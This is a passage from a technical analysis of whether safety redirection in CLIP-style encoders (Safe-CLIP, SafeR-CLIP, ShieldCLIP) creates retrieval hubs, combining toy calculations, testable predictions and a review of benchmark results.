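| 50 at one target | 10 | about 60 | about 10 | 31.6 |
| 500 at separate, evenly spread targets | None | – | about 10 | about 0 |

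When each harmful query has its own target, the queries still fill 5,000 places, but these are spread across the gallery. This kind of hub therefore comes from reusing targets rather than from redirection itself. Moderate reuse has little effect. If SafeR-CLIP selected targets at random, about eight queries at most would be expected to share one, and they would add only eight to the k-occurrence of each nearby item.

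In a perfectly even gallery, the skewness is the same whether 50 or 500 queries share the target, because any small group of raised counts stands out. Real galleries are already uneven. Suppose the k-occurrences start with a skewness of 1.88, the median Alomari and colleagues found for photographs, and a standard deviation of 10, an invented figure. If the ten items near the target are otherwise ordinary, sending 50 queries there raises the skewness only to 1.93, even though each of the ten items would have about six times the average k-occurrence. Sending 100 queries raises the skewness to 2.5, and sending 500 raises it to about 20.

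As in the handgun example, harmless searches do not change as long as the embeddings of the harmless queries and the gallery do not move. Every item in the first row of the table has a k-occurrence of 9.5 when only the other 9,500 queries are counted. Search gets worse for people whose queries are redirected, including those whose harmless queries the encoder wrongly treats as harmful, because they all see the same few results.

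### When harmful gallery items move

Moving stored images has almost the opposite effect. Suppose 300 unsafe images are moved exactly onto the embedding of one safe photograph. That photograph's caption now has 301 equally good matches. If the system breaks ties at random, the correct photograph appears in the top ten about 3.3% of the time (10/301), so a search with this harmless caption returns almost only unsafe images.

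The safe photograph becomes less of a hub. If it used to be in ten lists, once at each rank from first to tenth, the crowd now fills each of those lists from the photograph's old rank downwards. That makes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 places, or an average of 0.18 for each of the 301 images. Most of them will be antihubs, and the harmless images that they push out of the lists lose 45 places in total. A count of hubs would miss this failure, even though the failure exposes ordinary users to the content that redirection should keep away from them.

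Giving every unsafe image its own target does not fully solve this. If each safe photograph shares its embedding with one unsafe image, a search using the photograph's caption returns it first only half the time, so an encoder that was perfect beforehand would fall to an R@1 of 50% without any hubs. The drop should be smaller in practice, because training rarely makes two embeddings identical and the preservation losses favour the safe photograph. There would be no such drop in a gallery that contains only safe images.

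When harmful queries and harmful images are both redirected to the same safe target, the queries may retrieve those images. If 500 queries have exactly the same embedding, they all return the same ten images near the target, and most of those are likely to be unsafe, so redirecting both would have achieved little.

### When ordinary queries are affected

Redirected images can also become hubs for ordinary queries, but only if their new embeddings are central relative to those queries. For embeddings of length 1, an item's average similarity to the queries is its dot product with the average query embedding, so items that point in nearly the same direction as that average are more likely to become hubs. A generic photograph of people in a room is a better candidate than a photograph of a snowboarder in mid-air, which few captions resemble.

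Averaging several targets moves the result towards the middle, and one can calculate how far. Take three harmless captions whose similarity to each other is 0.5 and whose similarity to the average direction is 0.6. Their sum has a length of √(3 + 6 × 0.5) = 2.45 and a dot product of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 with the average direction. After scaling to length 1, its similarity to that direction is 1.8/2.45, or about 0.73. For n captions with similarity ρ to each other and similarity s to the average direction, the result is

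s √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ).

Averaging two such captions gives 0.69, and averaging more can never give above 0.85. If the captions are very alike, with a ρ of 0.9, averaging three gives only 0.62. The version of SafeR-CLIP that averages the two or three closest captions should therefore have a modest effect, unless those captions differ a lot.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that all queries and gallery items have a similarity of 0.6 to the same average direction, and that the similarity between a query and an item follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 gallery items, an item needs a similarity of about 0.67 to enter a query's top-ten list, and an ordinary item enters 10 lists per 10,000 queries. An item at the averaged position has a similarity of 0.73 to the average direction. Its similarities to the queries have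 a higher mean, 0.44, but a smaller standard deviation, 0.085, and it enters about 36 lists per 10,000 queries. An item with a similarity of 0.9 to the average direction would enter about 90.

An item exactly in the average direction would enter no top-ten list, because its similarity of 0.6 to every query is never high enough to be among the ten best of 10,000. Salvy and colleagues describe a related effect in bell-shaped data, where points are closer to each other than to the centre until the number of dimensions is large enough. With more points, this change happens at a higher number of dimensions because each point has closer neighbours. In the model, an item in a gallery of only 100 would need a similarity of about 0.49 to enter a top-ten list, so the exactly average item would be in practically every list. Very generic targets are therefore most dangerous in small galleries.

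The captions that SafeR-CLIP's selection rule reuses most are hubs for the harmful captions, so they are likely to be more central than average. Harmful images redirected to them could become hubs for ordinary captions too. This depends on captions that are central for harmful queries also being central for harmless ones, which is likely but not certain.

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, which adds a further risk. In a search for photographs, the queries are captions, so the relevant average lies in the text region. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP both use a loss that draws harmful images towards harmless captions. If training moved a harmful image part of the way into the text region, the image could be closer to captions in general than ordinary photographs are, and it might then become a hub even if no other image shared its target. Whether this happens depends on the balance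 between the losses, since an image can also move closer to a harmless caption while staying in the image region.

### Which classes gain predictions

In zero-shot classification, the class prompts are the gallery, and retraining the text encoder moves their embeddings. Trosten and colleagues describe the risk of hubs in a similar task, where a classifier has only one or a few labelled images per class. If one of those images is a hub, the classifier assigns many pictures to its class regardless of what they show.

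Suppose that retraining shifts all class prompts in a common direction u, of length 1, but by different amounts. Let p꜀ be the old embedding of the prompt for class c, and a꜀ the size of its shift. If the images stay where they were, and one ignores the rescaling to length 1 for a moment, the similarity of image x to the prompt becomes

x · p꜀ + a꜀ (x · u).

Because of the second term, the classes with the largest shifts gain predictions if the images' average similarity to u is positive and lose predictions if it is negative. If every prompt shifts by the same amount, the order of the classes does not change. Sato and colleagues derived and tested a related formula for a different kind of shift. The second term also resembles the reverse of a common correction for hubs. Pan and colleagues show that this correction amounts to adding a fixed number to each gallery item's similarities, with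 a lower number for items that are close to many queries.

For example, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 to the "cat" prompt, 0.26 to the "dog" prompt and 0.2 to u. If the cat prompt shifts by 0.1 along u and the dog prompt by 0.2, the similarities become 0.29 and 0.30, and the prediction changes from cat to dog. If both prompts were originally at right angles to u, rescaling them to unit length gives 0.289 and 0.294, so the prediction is still dog. An image with a lead of 0.05 for cat would have kept its label. The shift therefore mostly affects images whose top similarities were already close, and classes that are easily confused with others should change the most.

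Redirection could plausibly shift some prompts more than others. The prompts for ImageNet's revolver and rifle classes resemble the captions that training redirects, but the teapot prompt does not. If u points towards typical harmless content, the revolver prompt moves further in that direction than the teapot prompt, so its score rises more on ordinary photographs. The classifier would then label some ambiguous pictures of harmless objects as revolvers.

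The shifted prompt could also miss actual revolvers. Suppose the revolver prompt shifts by one unit along u, at right angles to its old direction. After rescaling, its old content counts for only 71% as much. A revolver photograph with a similarity of 0.30 to the old prompt and 0.05 to u would now score 0.35/1.41, or 0.25. An unchanged "holster" prompt with a score of 0.26 would then rank higher. The revolver class could lose its own images and gain others while its total number of predictions hardly changed, so the total would not reveal the problem. The same calculation applies to prompts that describe groups of people.

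### Predictions that evidence could refute

Each prediction compares the redirected encoder with the safe-only control on the same queries and gallery. The predictions range from almost certain results of arithmetic to guesses about how training affects the embeddings.

1. Among harmful queries, the k-occurrences of items near a target should rise with the number of queries that share it. If heavily reused targets gain no more than others, either the queries do not reach their targets or reuse does not matter.

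2. Methods that give each harmful input its own target, such as Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP, should add fewer hubs than methods that reuse targets heavily. Equally strong hubs in Safe-CLIP would count against reuse as the main cause. If those hubs lay near the average of many targets, the likely explanation would be that the encoder had failed to learn which target belonged to which input.

3. Hubs caused only by redirected queries should disappear when one counts harmless queries alone. Any that remain must come from changes to the gallery or to the harmless queries themselves.

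4. In a mixed gallery, harmless captions should return more unsafe images when many of those images share a target, and the safe photographs at such targets should lose k-occurrences. If the safe photographs gain them instead, the crowding account is wrong.

5. New hubs for harmless queries should have a higher similarity to the average query than other items do, or be close to the centre of a cluster. New hubs with neither property would need a different explanation.

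6. Redirected images should be more central in SafeR-CLIP with averaged targets than in the standard version. In a small gallery, they should also appear in more harmless searches. If they are no more central, the captions that were averaged were probably too similar to each other.

7. In zero-shot classification, the classes that gain predictions should be those with the largest bonus a꜀ (x · u), averaged over the images, after allowing for rescaling. If the bonuses do not predict the gains, a common shift is a poor description of how retraining moves the prompts.

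## What the benchmark results of redirected encoders show

Benchmarks of redirected encoders report accuracy rather than k-occurrences, so they can test the hub explanation only indirectly. The SafeR-CLIP paper has the most useful comparison because it includes a safe-only control. Yousaf and colleagues trained the control, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP from the same CLIP model on ViSU with identical settings. The control used only the preservation losses, so Safe-CLIP differs from it only in its redirection losses.

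### Accuracy with and without redirection

The team measured zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets: ImageNet, four variants of it, and collections of everyday objects, pets, flowers, cars, human actions and textures. They also tested searches for photographs on ViSU (about 5,000 test entries) and NSFWCaps (1,000). The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy and the search R@1, both in per cent.

| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy | Harmless captions, ViSU | Harmful captions, ViSU | Harmless captions, NSFWCaps | Harmful captions, NSFWCaps |
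|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3 | 36.8 | 2.8 | 69.6 | 3.8 |
| Safe-only control | 67.3 | 54.5 | 2.0 | 78.9 | 4.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 49.1 | 14.5 | 76.6 | 35.4 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 52.0 | 27.9 | 81.8 | 79.5 |

For a harmful caption, the gallery contains both harmless photographs and harmful images, and only the harmless photograph from the same entry counts as correct. The gallery for harmless captions contains only harmless photographs.

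Safe-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 22.1 points below CLIP's. The control's accuracy fell 7.0 points without any redirection, so the other 15.1 points can be attributed to Safe-CLIP's redirection losses. By the same calculation, SafeR-CLIP's redirection losses reduced accuracy by 7.1 points. The team used a single random seed, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

Both redirected encoders find the right photograph for ViSU's harmless captions more often than CLIP does, but the control does better still, so the gain probably comes from further training on captions of this kind rather than from redirection. Safe-CLIP's R@1 is 5.4 points below the control's, and SafeR-CLIP's is 2.5 points below. On NSFWCaps, SafeR-CLIP scores 2.9 points above the control. If redirection created new hubs among the harmless photographs, they displaced few correct results.

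Safe-CLIP also loses accuracy on classes unrelated to harm. D’Incà and colleagues tested it on 17 datasets, including the same 11. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.6% on car models and from 79.3% to 50.7% on flower species. These classes are easy to confuse, so the losses fit the prediction that shifting the class prompts mostly changes close decisions, but almost any other disturbance of the embeddings would explain them equally well.

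Accuracy limits how far predictions can concentrate on one class. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, has ten classes with 1,000 test pictures each, and Safe-CLIP classified 88.8% of them correctly. Even if every error went to the same class, that class would receive at most 2,120 predictions instead of 1,000. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite images, accuracy fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Almost three quarters of those predictions are wrong, and the errors could all fall in one class or be spread over all ten.

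An encoder can also lose this much accuracy without any redirection targets. Unsafe Weights Manipulation, which reverses the signs of selected weights, lowered average accuracy over the 17 datasets from 72.7% to 61.3%. D'Incà and colleagues also tried two methods that remove weights, which lowered it to 56.3% and 43.3%. Safe-CLIP's 54.2% falls between those two results. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for hubs, because different changes to an encoder produce drops of similar size.

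Safe-CLIP's scores differ between papers, partly because Yousaf and colleagues retrained it with changes such as using batches of 48 entries instead of 128. Their version has an R@1 of 14.5% for ViSU's harmful captions, while D'Incà and colleagues report 7.9%. The zero-shot results agree better. On the 11 shared datasets, D'Incà and colleagues' figures average 73.8% for CLIP and 53.9% for Safe-CLIP, close to the 74.3% and 52.2% in the table.

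Reported accuracy also depends on how the encoder is tested. The ShieldCLIP paper reports 74.8% accuracy for the original CLIP on the Caltech-101 object dataset, while D'Incà and colleagues report 88.7%. Comparisons between encoders are therefore safest within a single paper.

### Accuracy rose when targets could repeat

If target reuse were the main reason for the lost accuracy, a method that allows more reuse should lose more accuracy. Yousaf and colleagues turned Safe-CLIP into SafeR-CLIP in three steps and tested the encoder after each. The retrieval columns give R@1 on ViSU.

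| Version | Zero-shot accuracy | Harmful captions | Harmful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 14.5 | 23.8 |
| With the relative loss | 56.4 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| With the nearest caption as target | 58.6 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| With staged training | 60.2 | 27.9 | 24.6 |

The relative loss removes the penalty for crowding many harmful inputs together, and choosing the nearest caption lets many of them share a target. Both changes should make hubs more likely, yet accuracy rose by 4.2 points and then by another 2.2. This is evidence against target reuse being the main cause of the lost accuracy.

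The benchmark results do not show that SafeR-CLIP has no hubs. A harmful input moves less when its target is nearer, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from reusing targets. The results also do not show how often targets were reused. Hubs caused by shared targets should appear mainly in harmful searches, so zero-shot classification, which compares ordinary pictures with class prompts, may not reveal them.

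Yousaf and colleagues trace the lost accuracy instead to Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss, which pushes harmful captions away from good replacements in the same batch. They argue that this damages relationships CLIP had already learned. How often the loss pushes good replacements away depends on how common they are. If one harmless caption in 100 were a good replacement, about 38% of batches would include at least one among the 47 other entries. If only one in 1,000 were, fewer than 5% would.

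The 4.2-point gain from the relative loss supports this explanation, but part of the gain might come from gentler training. The old loss divides similarities by τ, which makes training push much harder on the encoder when τ is small, while the relative loss has no such division. Consistent with this, SafeR-CLIP's weights stayed closer to the original CLIP's than Safe-CLIP's did, although the smaller distance to the new targets could also explain that.

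Averaging the two or three nearest captions should move targets towards the middle of the harmless captions. Zero-shot accuracy changed little, from 60.2% with one caption to 59.6% with two and 59.9% with three. R@1 fell more, from 24.6% to 21.6% and then 19.4% for harmful images, and from 27.9% to 26.6% and then 25.5% for harmful captions.

Either more central or less precise targets could explain why harmful inputs retrieved their own counterparts less often. Harmless captions had almost the same R@1 in all three versions, between 51.9% and 52.0%. Those searches used only harmless photographs, so they don't test whether redirected images become hubs in ordinary users' searches.

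The main pattern also appears in SigLIP, another pair of image and text encoders that Google trained with a different loss. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's method and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's. On NSFWCaps, its R@1 for harmful captions rose from 18.1% to 46.7% with Safe-CLIP's method and to 72.1% with SafeR-CLIP's. SafeR-CLIP's advantage is therefore not limited to one CLIP model. Without a safe-only control for SigLIP, it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss is due to redirection.

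ShieldCLIP's accuracy is another reason to doubt that accuracy depends mainly on reuse. Poppi and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on six datasets, two of general objects and four of small pictures, scenes and food. Their results average 80.2% for CLIP, 73.4% for Safe-CLIP, 77.1% for SafeR-CLIP and 78.6% for ShieldCLIP. Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP both take a harmful item's target from its own entry, yet Safe-CLIP lost the most accuracy and ShieldCLIP the least. SafeR-CLIP, which allows more reuse, falls between them. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of reuse, because the methods also differ in their data and losses, and ShieldCLIP avoids redirecting items that are already harmless.

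### What R@1 can rule out

R@1 limits how large a hub can be among first-ranked results. Suppose that each of n queries has a different correct photograph and that R@1 is r. The rn correct searches must return rn different photographs. At worst, all the failed searches return one and the same photograph, which may also be the correct result for its own query. No photograph can therefore rank first for more than

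1 + (1 − r)n

queries.

On NSFWCaps, SafeR-CLIP retrieves the correct photograph for 795 of the 1,000 harmful captions. The other 205 could all return the same photograph, so one photograph could be returned for at most 206 captions, including its own. For Safe-CLIP, the limit is 647. With harmful images as queries, SafeR-CLIP retrieves the correct harmless caption 72.3% of the time, so one caption could be returned for at most 278 images.

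On NSFWCaps, SafeR-CLIP's R@1 is almost as high for harmful captions (79.5%) as for harmless ones (81.8%), so most redirected captions evidently keep enough of their content to retrieve different photographs. This rules out the worst form of collapse, in which nearly every harmful caption returns the same generic photograph. But NSFWCaps is a favourable test because its pairs are so closely matched.

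A good R@1 limits the size of the largest hub, but large hubs remain possible below that limit, so results may not be evenly spread. The gallery contains 2,000 images, half of them harmful, and there are 1,000 queries, so the average image ranks first for 0.5 queries. A photograph that ranked first for 206 queries would have 412 times the average. If the other 794 correct photographs each ranked first once, the skewness would be about 44, close to the maximum for a gallery of this size.

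R@1 also measures only whether the correct result ranks first. One photograph could therefore rank second for nearly all 1,000 captions without changing the score. It would still be a hub at k = 10, because it would appear in almost every top-10 list.

The limit excludes much less on ViSU. SafeR-CLIP finds the correct photograph for 27.9% of about 5,000 harmful captions, so the other 3,600 or so searches could all return the same wrong photograph. Poppi and colleagues found that SafeR-CLIP's top result on ViSU was harmful for 37.1% of such captions. If their test matches the original one closely enough to combine the figures, about 35% of the captions, or 1,750, return a wrong but harmless photograph, and a single harmless photograph could be the result for about that many.

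Many of these 1,750 results may be sensible replacements. For the ViSU entry that pairs theft from a cash register with a snowboarder, a photograph of an ordinary shop would count as an error. SafeR-CLIP is trained to move such captions towards more similar harmless ones, but the snowboarder is still the only correct answer in the test. The large gap between ViSU and NSFWCaps therefore partly reflects the quality of the pairs.

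R@1 can also change with general search accuracy, not only with safety, as D'Incà and colleagues point out. One of their weight-removal methods made search less accurate in general without making harmful images more likely to outrank their harmless counterparts. It lowered R@1 for ViSU's harmful captions from 2.1% to 1.4%, which on its own would suggest a loss of safety. But when they compared only the harmless and harmful image from the same entry, the harmless one scored higher for 5.3% of the captions, almost the same as CLIP's 5.2%.

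### Why few harmful results can hide a hub

Many safety tests report the share of searches whose top result is harmful. Because any harmless result counts as a success, this measure avoids ViSU's problem of badly matched pairs but cannot detect a harmless hub. The share is 0% whether 1,000 violent captions return 1,000 suitable peaceful photographs or all return the same photograph of an empty beach.

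Poppi and colleagues used this measure to compare several encoders. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the top result was harmful. They mixed images from NudeNet, a collection of real photographs with nudity, with harmless images from the internet. They used NudeNet photographs as queries for the searches from images to captions.

| Encoder | Captions to images, ViSUv2 | Captions to images, ViSU | Captions to images, NudeNet | Images to captions, ViSUv2 | Images to captions, ViSU | Images to captions, NudeNet |
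|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2 | 90.9 | 57.1 | 95.4 | 90.5 | 65.6 |
| HySAC | 32.1 | 18.7 | 3.8 | 79.4 | 74.9 | 15.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 62.9 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 71.2 | 57.7 | 28.8 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 21.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 17.7 | 70.3 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.0 |

ShieldCLIP returns few harmful results in most of these tests, but SafeR-CLIP is much less consistent on the real photographs. With SafeR-CLIP, searches using harmful captions never returned a NudeNet photograph first, but searches using NudeNet photographs returned a harmful caption 70.3% of the time, more often than with the original CLIP. Two other collections of real harmful images gave the same pattern, with 0.0% for caption searches and about 53% for image searches.

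Yousaf and colleagues had reported quite different figures for SafeR-CLIP on NudeNet: 27.0% from captions to images and 10.7% from images to captions. They used captions from ViSU instead of ViSUv2, along with 10,000 harmless photographs and captions from the internet. A few hubs could make the result this sensitive to the gallery. If a few captions were nearest to most of the photographs, the score would depend largely on whether those captions were harmful. Hubs are only one possible explanation, since the two teams' test procedures may also have differed in other ways.

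A perfect score on harmful captions can be misleading. The version of ShieldCLIP trained only with cosine losses had one, but when the team used its text encoder in an image generator, the pictures no longer matched ordinary COCO captions. Their average similarity to the captions was 0.096, compared with 0.255 for the full ShieldCLIP. Training without comparisons between items had disrupted harmless prompts too, although this could happen with or without hubs.

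Some of the other tests give more reason to think that redirecting harmless items makes searches less safe. When Poppi and colleagues treated every generated item in ViSUv2 as harmful, the share of harmful results rose from 3.5% to 14.1% for caption queries and from 20.8% to 26.6% for image queries. Crowding could contribute to these increases, but the team's explanation is that the wrong labels give the encoder conflicting training signals.

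Training also benefited from a loss that keeps the caption and image in a harmful pair similar to each other and different from other pairs. Without this loss, the share of harmful results for ViSU's image queries rose from 22.6% to 30.7%. This fits the idea that comparisons with other pairs stop redirected items from clustering.

### Harmless searches among harmful images

The tests above use either harmful queries or a gallery without harmful images. But someone searching an unfiltered collection with a harmless query might get a harmful image that redirection has moved close to the query. D’Incà and colleagues examined a small version of this situation by comparing each harmless ViSU caption's similarity to the harmless photograph and to the harmful image from the same entry.

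| Query | Harmless match scores higher, CLIP | Harmless match scores higher, Safe-CLIP | Harmless match scores higher, Unsafe Weights Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless caption | 73.1% | 50.1% | 71.2% |
| Harmful caption | 5.2% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| Harmless photograph | 87.4% | 81.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmful image | 7.6% | 34.1% | 20.5% |

Safe-CLIP gave safer results for harmful queries but less safe results for harmless ones. The share of harmless captions matched to the safe image rather than the harmful one fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, a loss of roughly 1,150 captions out of about 5,000. D'Incà and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made CLIP forget useful knowledge. They did not include a safe-only control, so some of the change might have occurred without redirection.

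Safe-CLIP's contrastive redirection loss probably moved harmful images towards harmless captions without moving them far enough from harmful ones. The harmful images must still have different embeddings from their paired harmless photographs. If each pair had merged, the winner would be random, which would explain the 50.1% figure. But the harmless photograph would then also win half the time for harmful captions, and it won only 19.0% of the time.

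This supports the concern that redirection can bring harmful gallery items into ordinary searches. It does not show that they become hubs, because the test compared each caption with only two images. A harmful image that beats the photograph for its own caption might be far from all other captions, or it might be close to hundreds of them. Only in the second case could it become a hub in a full gallery.

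### Damage to harmless prompts in image generators

Image generators can also be used to test whether redirection leaves harmless embeddings intact, although they do not search for nearest neighbours. In a 2026 study of Stable Diffusion, an image generator built on CLIP's text encoder, Yousaf and colleagues argued that common tests miss much of the damage to harmless prompts.

The TIFA benchmark tests how well a generated picture matches its prompt by having a model answer questions about the picture, such as how many objects it contains and what colour they are. It covers 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. The generator scored 76.3 with its original text encoder, 60.1 with Safe-CLIP's and 60.7 with SafeR-CLIP's. SafeR-CLIP's advantage over Safe-CLIP was therefore 0.6 points, compared with 8 points in zero-shot classification.

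Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP again scored similarly on GenEval, a test of objects, colours and counts, at 39.1 and 39.5, compared with 60.8 for the original. Scores on two-object prompts fell especially sharply, from 34.9 to 9.2 and 9.3. Choosing nearer targets may preserve the distinctions needed to recognise a dog or a car but not those needed to draw two particular objects together. Some of SafeR-CLIP's advantage in zero-shot classification could also come from the image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not use.

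Retraining makes this comparison uncertain as well. The study followed the SafeR-CLIP paper's settings for Safe-CLIP and obtained an FID of 33.4. FID measures how much the overall statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, and lower is better. Poppi and colleagues, whose team created Safe-CLIP, reported 15.7 for Safe-CLIP and 25.4 for SafeR-CLIP, so the older method preserved picture quality better in their test.

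DES is the clearest example of hidden damage. Its FID was slightly better than the original generator's, 16.23 against 17.23, but its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6. On questions about food, the score fell from 84.1 to 71.1. So a redirected encoder can do well on a broad measure while losing distinctions that matter for particular prompts.

To look for a cause, Yousaf and colleagues measured how far harmless prompt embeddings lie from their average. For N embeddings z₁, …, z_N of length 1 with average z̄, the spread is

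S = (1/N) Σᵢ |zᵢ − z̄|².

DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against harmful prompts designed to be difficult, reduced it to 71% and had a lower TIFA score, 63.1. The team reported a similar relationship for Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP.

A smaller spread does not necessarily create hubs. Suppose training adds the same component to every prompt's embedding, at right angles to the differences between them. All the prompts become more similar, but each one's neighbours stay in the same order, so the k-occurrences do not change. Hubs become more likely if some prompts move closer to the average than others.

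Safety training also replaced many of the nearest neighbours of harmless prompts. The team compared each prompt's neighbours before and after training, dividing the number common to both lists by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged 0.52 for DES and 0.50 for AdvUnlearn. With five neighbours per list, as in the team's analysis of prompt categories, these averages correspond to keeping about 3.4 and 3.3 of the original five.

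This comparison is closer to a test for hubs than any accuracy score, but it doesn't count how often each prompt appears as a neighbour. If 1,000 prompts each gain one new neighbour, those neighbours could be 1,000 different prompts or the same prompt every time, and the overlap could be identical in both cases. The comparison also measures which prompts are near other prompts, while hubs in a photo search depend on which captions are near photographs.

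The study tested whether preserving these relationships helps. Adding a loss that prevents the spread from shrinking raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding a loss that preserves the relative similarities of neighbouring prompts raised it to 76.0, almost the original 76.3. With the second loss, the average success rate of attacks that try to produce unsafe pictures rose only from 1.0% to 1.7%. Most of DES's damage to harmless prompts was therefore avoidable. Changes in the relationships between those prompts probably caused much of it, but these changes could have occurred without creating any new hubs.

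## Experiments that track where changed embeddings and predictions go

When an encoder's accuracy falls, a hub appears only if many of the results it used to get right now go to the same place. Several experiments outside safety redirection recorded where such results went. In the most detailed one, Sato and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other.

### A shift that favours some classes

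Let g be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. Linear correction, the simplest method in the study, moves every image by −αg and every class prompt by +αg, where α sets the strength. At α = 0.5 the two averages coincide. Before the embeddings return to length 1, the similarity between image x and the prompt t꜀ for class c is

(x − αg) · (t꜀ + αg) = x · t꜀ + α(x · g) − α(g · t꜀) − α²|g|².

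For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between classes. The shift therefore gives class c a bonus of αb꜀, where

b꜀ = −g · t꜀.

Some classes gain more than others because the images move. The prompts also move, but all by the same amount, which alone would not change their order. Sato and colleagues point out that the same algebra applies to photo search, although they did not test it. If training moves all queries by a vector v, each gallery item's score changes by that item's dot product with v. Redirection could therefore favour the same few items even when every harmful query has its own target, provided the queries move in roughly the same direction.

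Writing out g shows which classes gain. The bias b꜀ is the prompt's similarity to the average text minus its similarity to the average image, so it is largest for prompts that resemble the other prompts but not the images. This agrees with hubness theory, because at α = 0.5 the average image has moved to the average text, and the prompts nearest that point have become central for the queries. Smaller shifts, however, often spread predictions more evenly and raised accuracy, possibly because the bias also penalises prompts that were already close to the average image, roughly as corrections for hubs do.

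A correct prediction changes from class y to class c when

α(b꜀ − bᵧ)

is larger than the original lead of y over c. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.27 to "dog", and the biases are 0.50 for cat and 0.58 for dog. The lead is 0.03 and the difference in bias is 0.08, so the prediction becomes "dog" once α exceeds 0.375.

Sato and colleagues tested the formula on ten datasets, including ImageNet, pets, flowers, food and aircraft. At α = 0.5, the rank correlation between a class's b꜀ and the number of predictions it received averaged 0.74 across datasets. The average was 0.80 for the increase in that number and 0.78 for the number of correct predictions the class took from other classes. The lowest correlation in any dataset was 0.53, for aircraft, so the formula identifies likely hubs but doesn't fully determine which classes become hubs.

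The study also included CLIPRefine, which retrains CLIP to bring image and text embeddings closer together. The table gives totals over the ten datasets and average shares for each method's most and least accurate settings.

| Setting | Errors corrected | Correct predictions lost | Share of losses going to one class | Share going to five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear correction, most accurate | 3,487 | 1,556 | 11.6% | 39.1% |
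| Linear correction, least accurate | 5,238 | 33,804 | 29.4% | 67.2% |
| CLIPRefine, most accurate | 6,430 | 3,547 | 15.6% | 46.0% |
| CLIPRefine, least accurate | 1,294 | 1,630 | 14.5% | 38.8% |

At the worst linear setting, an average of 67.2% of the lost predictions went to five classes. Two of the datasets have only ten classes, so their top five must take at least half of the losses, which raises the average somewhat. But this also applies to the other rows, and the difference between 39.1% and 67.2% is still large.

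CLIPRefine shows that retraining an encoder need not concentrate its errors strongly. Sato and colleagues measured the concentration of predictions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every class receives the same number of predictions and approaches 1 when one class among many receives them all. Within datasets, the coefficient's rank correlation with accuracy averaged −0.92 for linear correction and −0.49 for CLIPRefine. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when all classes have equally many images, a classifier without errors has a Gini coefficient of 0, and only errors can raise it.

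Caltech-101, where some classes have far more images than others, was an exception. CLIPRefine raised accuracy there from 85.7% to 87.1%, while the Gini coefficient rose from 0.416 to 0.427. The true labels have a coefficient of 0.402, so most of the concentration reflected the uneven class sizes. After Sato and colleagues divided the number of predictions for each class by its number of images, the coefficient's correlation with accuracy changed from 0.80 to −0.98.

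### Removing the bias again

Sato and colleagues tested whether the bias causes the concentration by subtracting αb꜀ from each class's score after the shift. Concentration fell in all ten datasets, and accuracy partly recovered in most of them. Adding the bias instead could make the results worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed only the suspected cause.

Subtracting the average image embedding from all image embeddings, and the average text embedding from all text embeddings, removed the effect almost completely. As α went from −0.5 to 0.5, accuracy varied by an average of 18.5 points without this step and 0.2 points with it. This result is almost mathematically guaranteed, because linear correction adds the same vector to every item of one medium and subtracting the average removes that vector.

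CSLS, a general correction for hubs that penalises items with very close neighbours, helped less. At α = 0.5, accuracy was 15.1 points below the unshifted model's, and CSLS reduced that gap to 7.4 points. Larger models had the same problem. At the same strength, the largest CLIP model in the study lost 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet.

These experiments show that moving CLIP's embeddings can create prediction hubs, and that a short formula can predict many of them. But they use linear correction, which is not a safety method and involves no harmful inputs or redirection targets. The causal explanation covers only linear correction's uniform shift, whereas safety training can move each embedding differently.

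### Where pictures of a forgotten class go

Machine unlearning retrains a model to lose a chosen concept. Some methods do this without specifying a replacement, so researchers can see where the inputs end up without an assigned target. In *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025) removed "dog" from a small version of CLIP and from MERU, a similar model whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space. The training pushes each dog picture away from its own caption and towards the captions of other dog pictures, while keeping all other pictures matched to their captions.

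The table shows percent zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10. The middle row for each model is a control that was trained further on everything except the dog data.

| Model | Dog pictures | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 66.4 | 59.4 |
| CLIP, further training only | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| CLIP, "dog" removed | 21.2 | 58.7 |
| MERU, original | 94.6 | 38.1 |
| MERU, further training only | 95.7 | 41.7 |
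| MERU, "dog" removed | 0.0 | 54.0 |

The controls still recognised dogs about as well as the original models, so the unlearning losses caused the change. CLIP labelled most of its misclassified dog pictures "cat", while MERU labelled them mainly "cat" or "horse". The test set has 1,000 pictures per class, so if MERU labelled more than half of the dog pictures "cat", that class gained over 500 wrong predictions.

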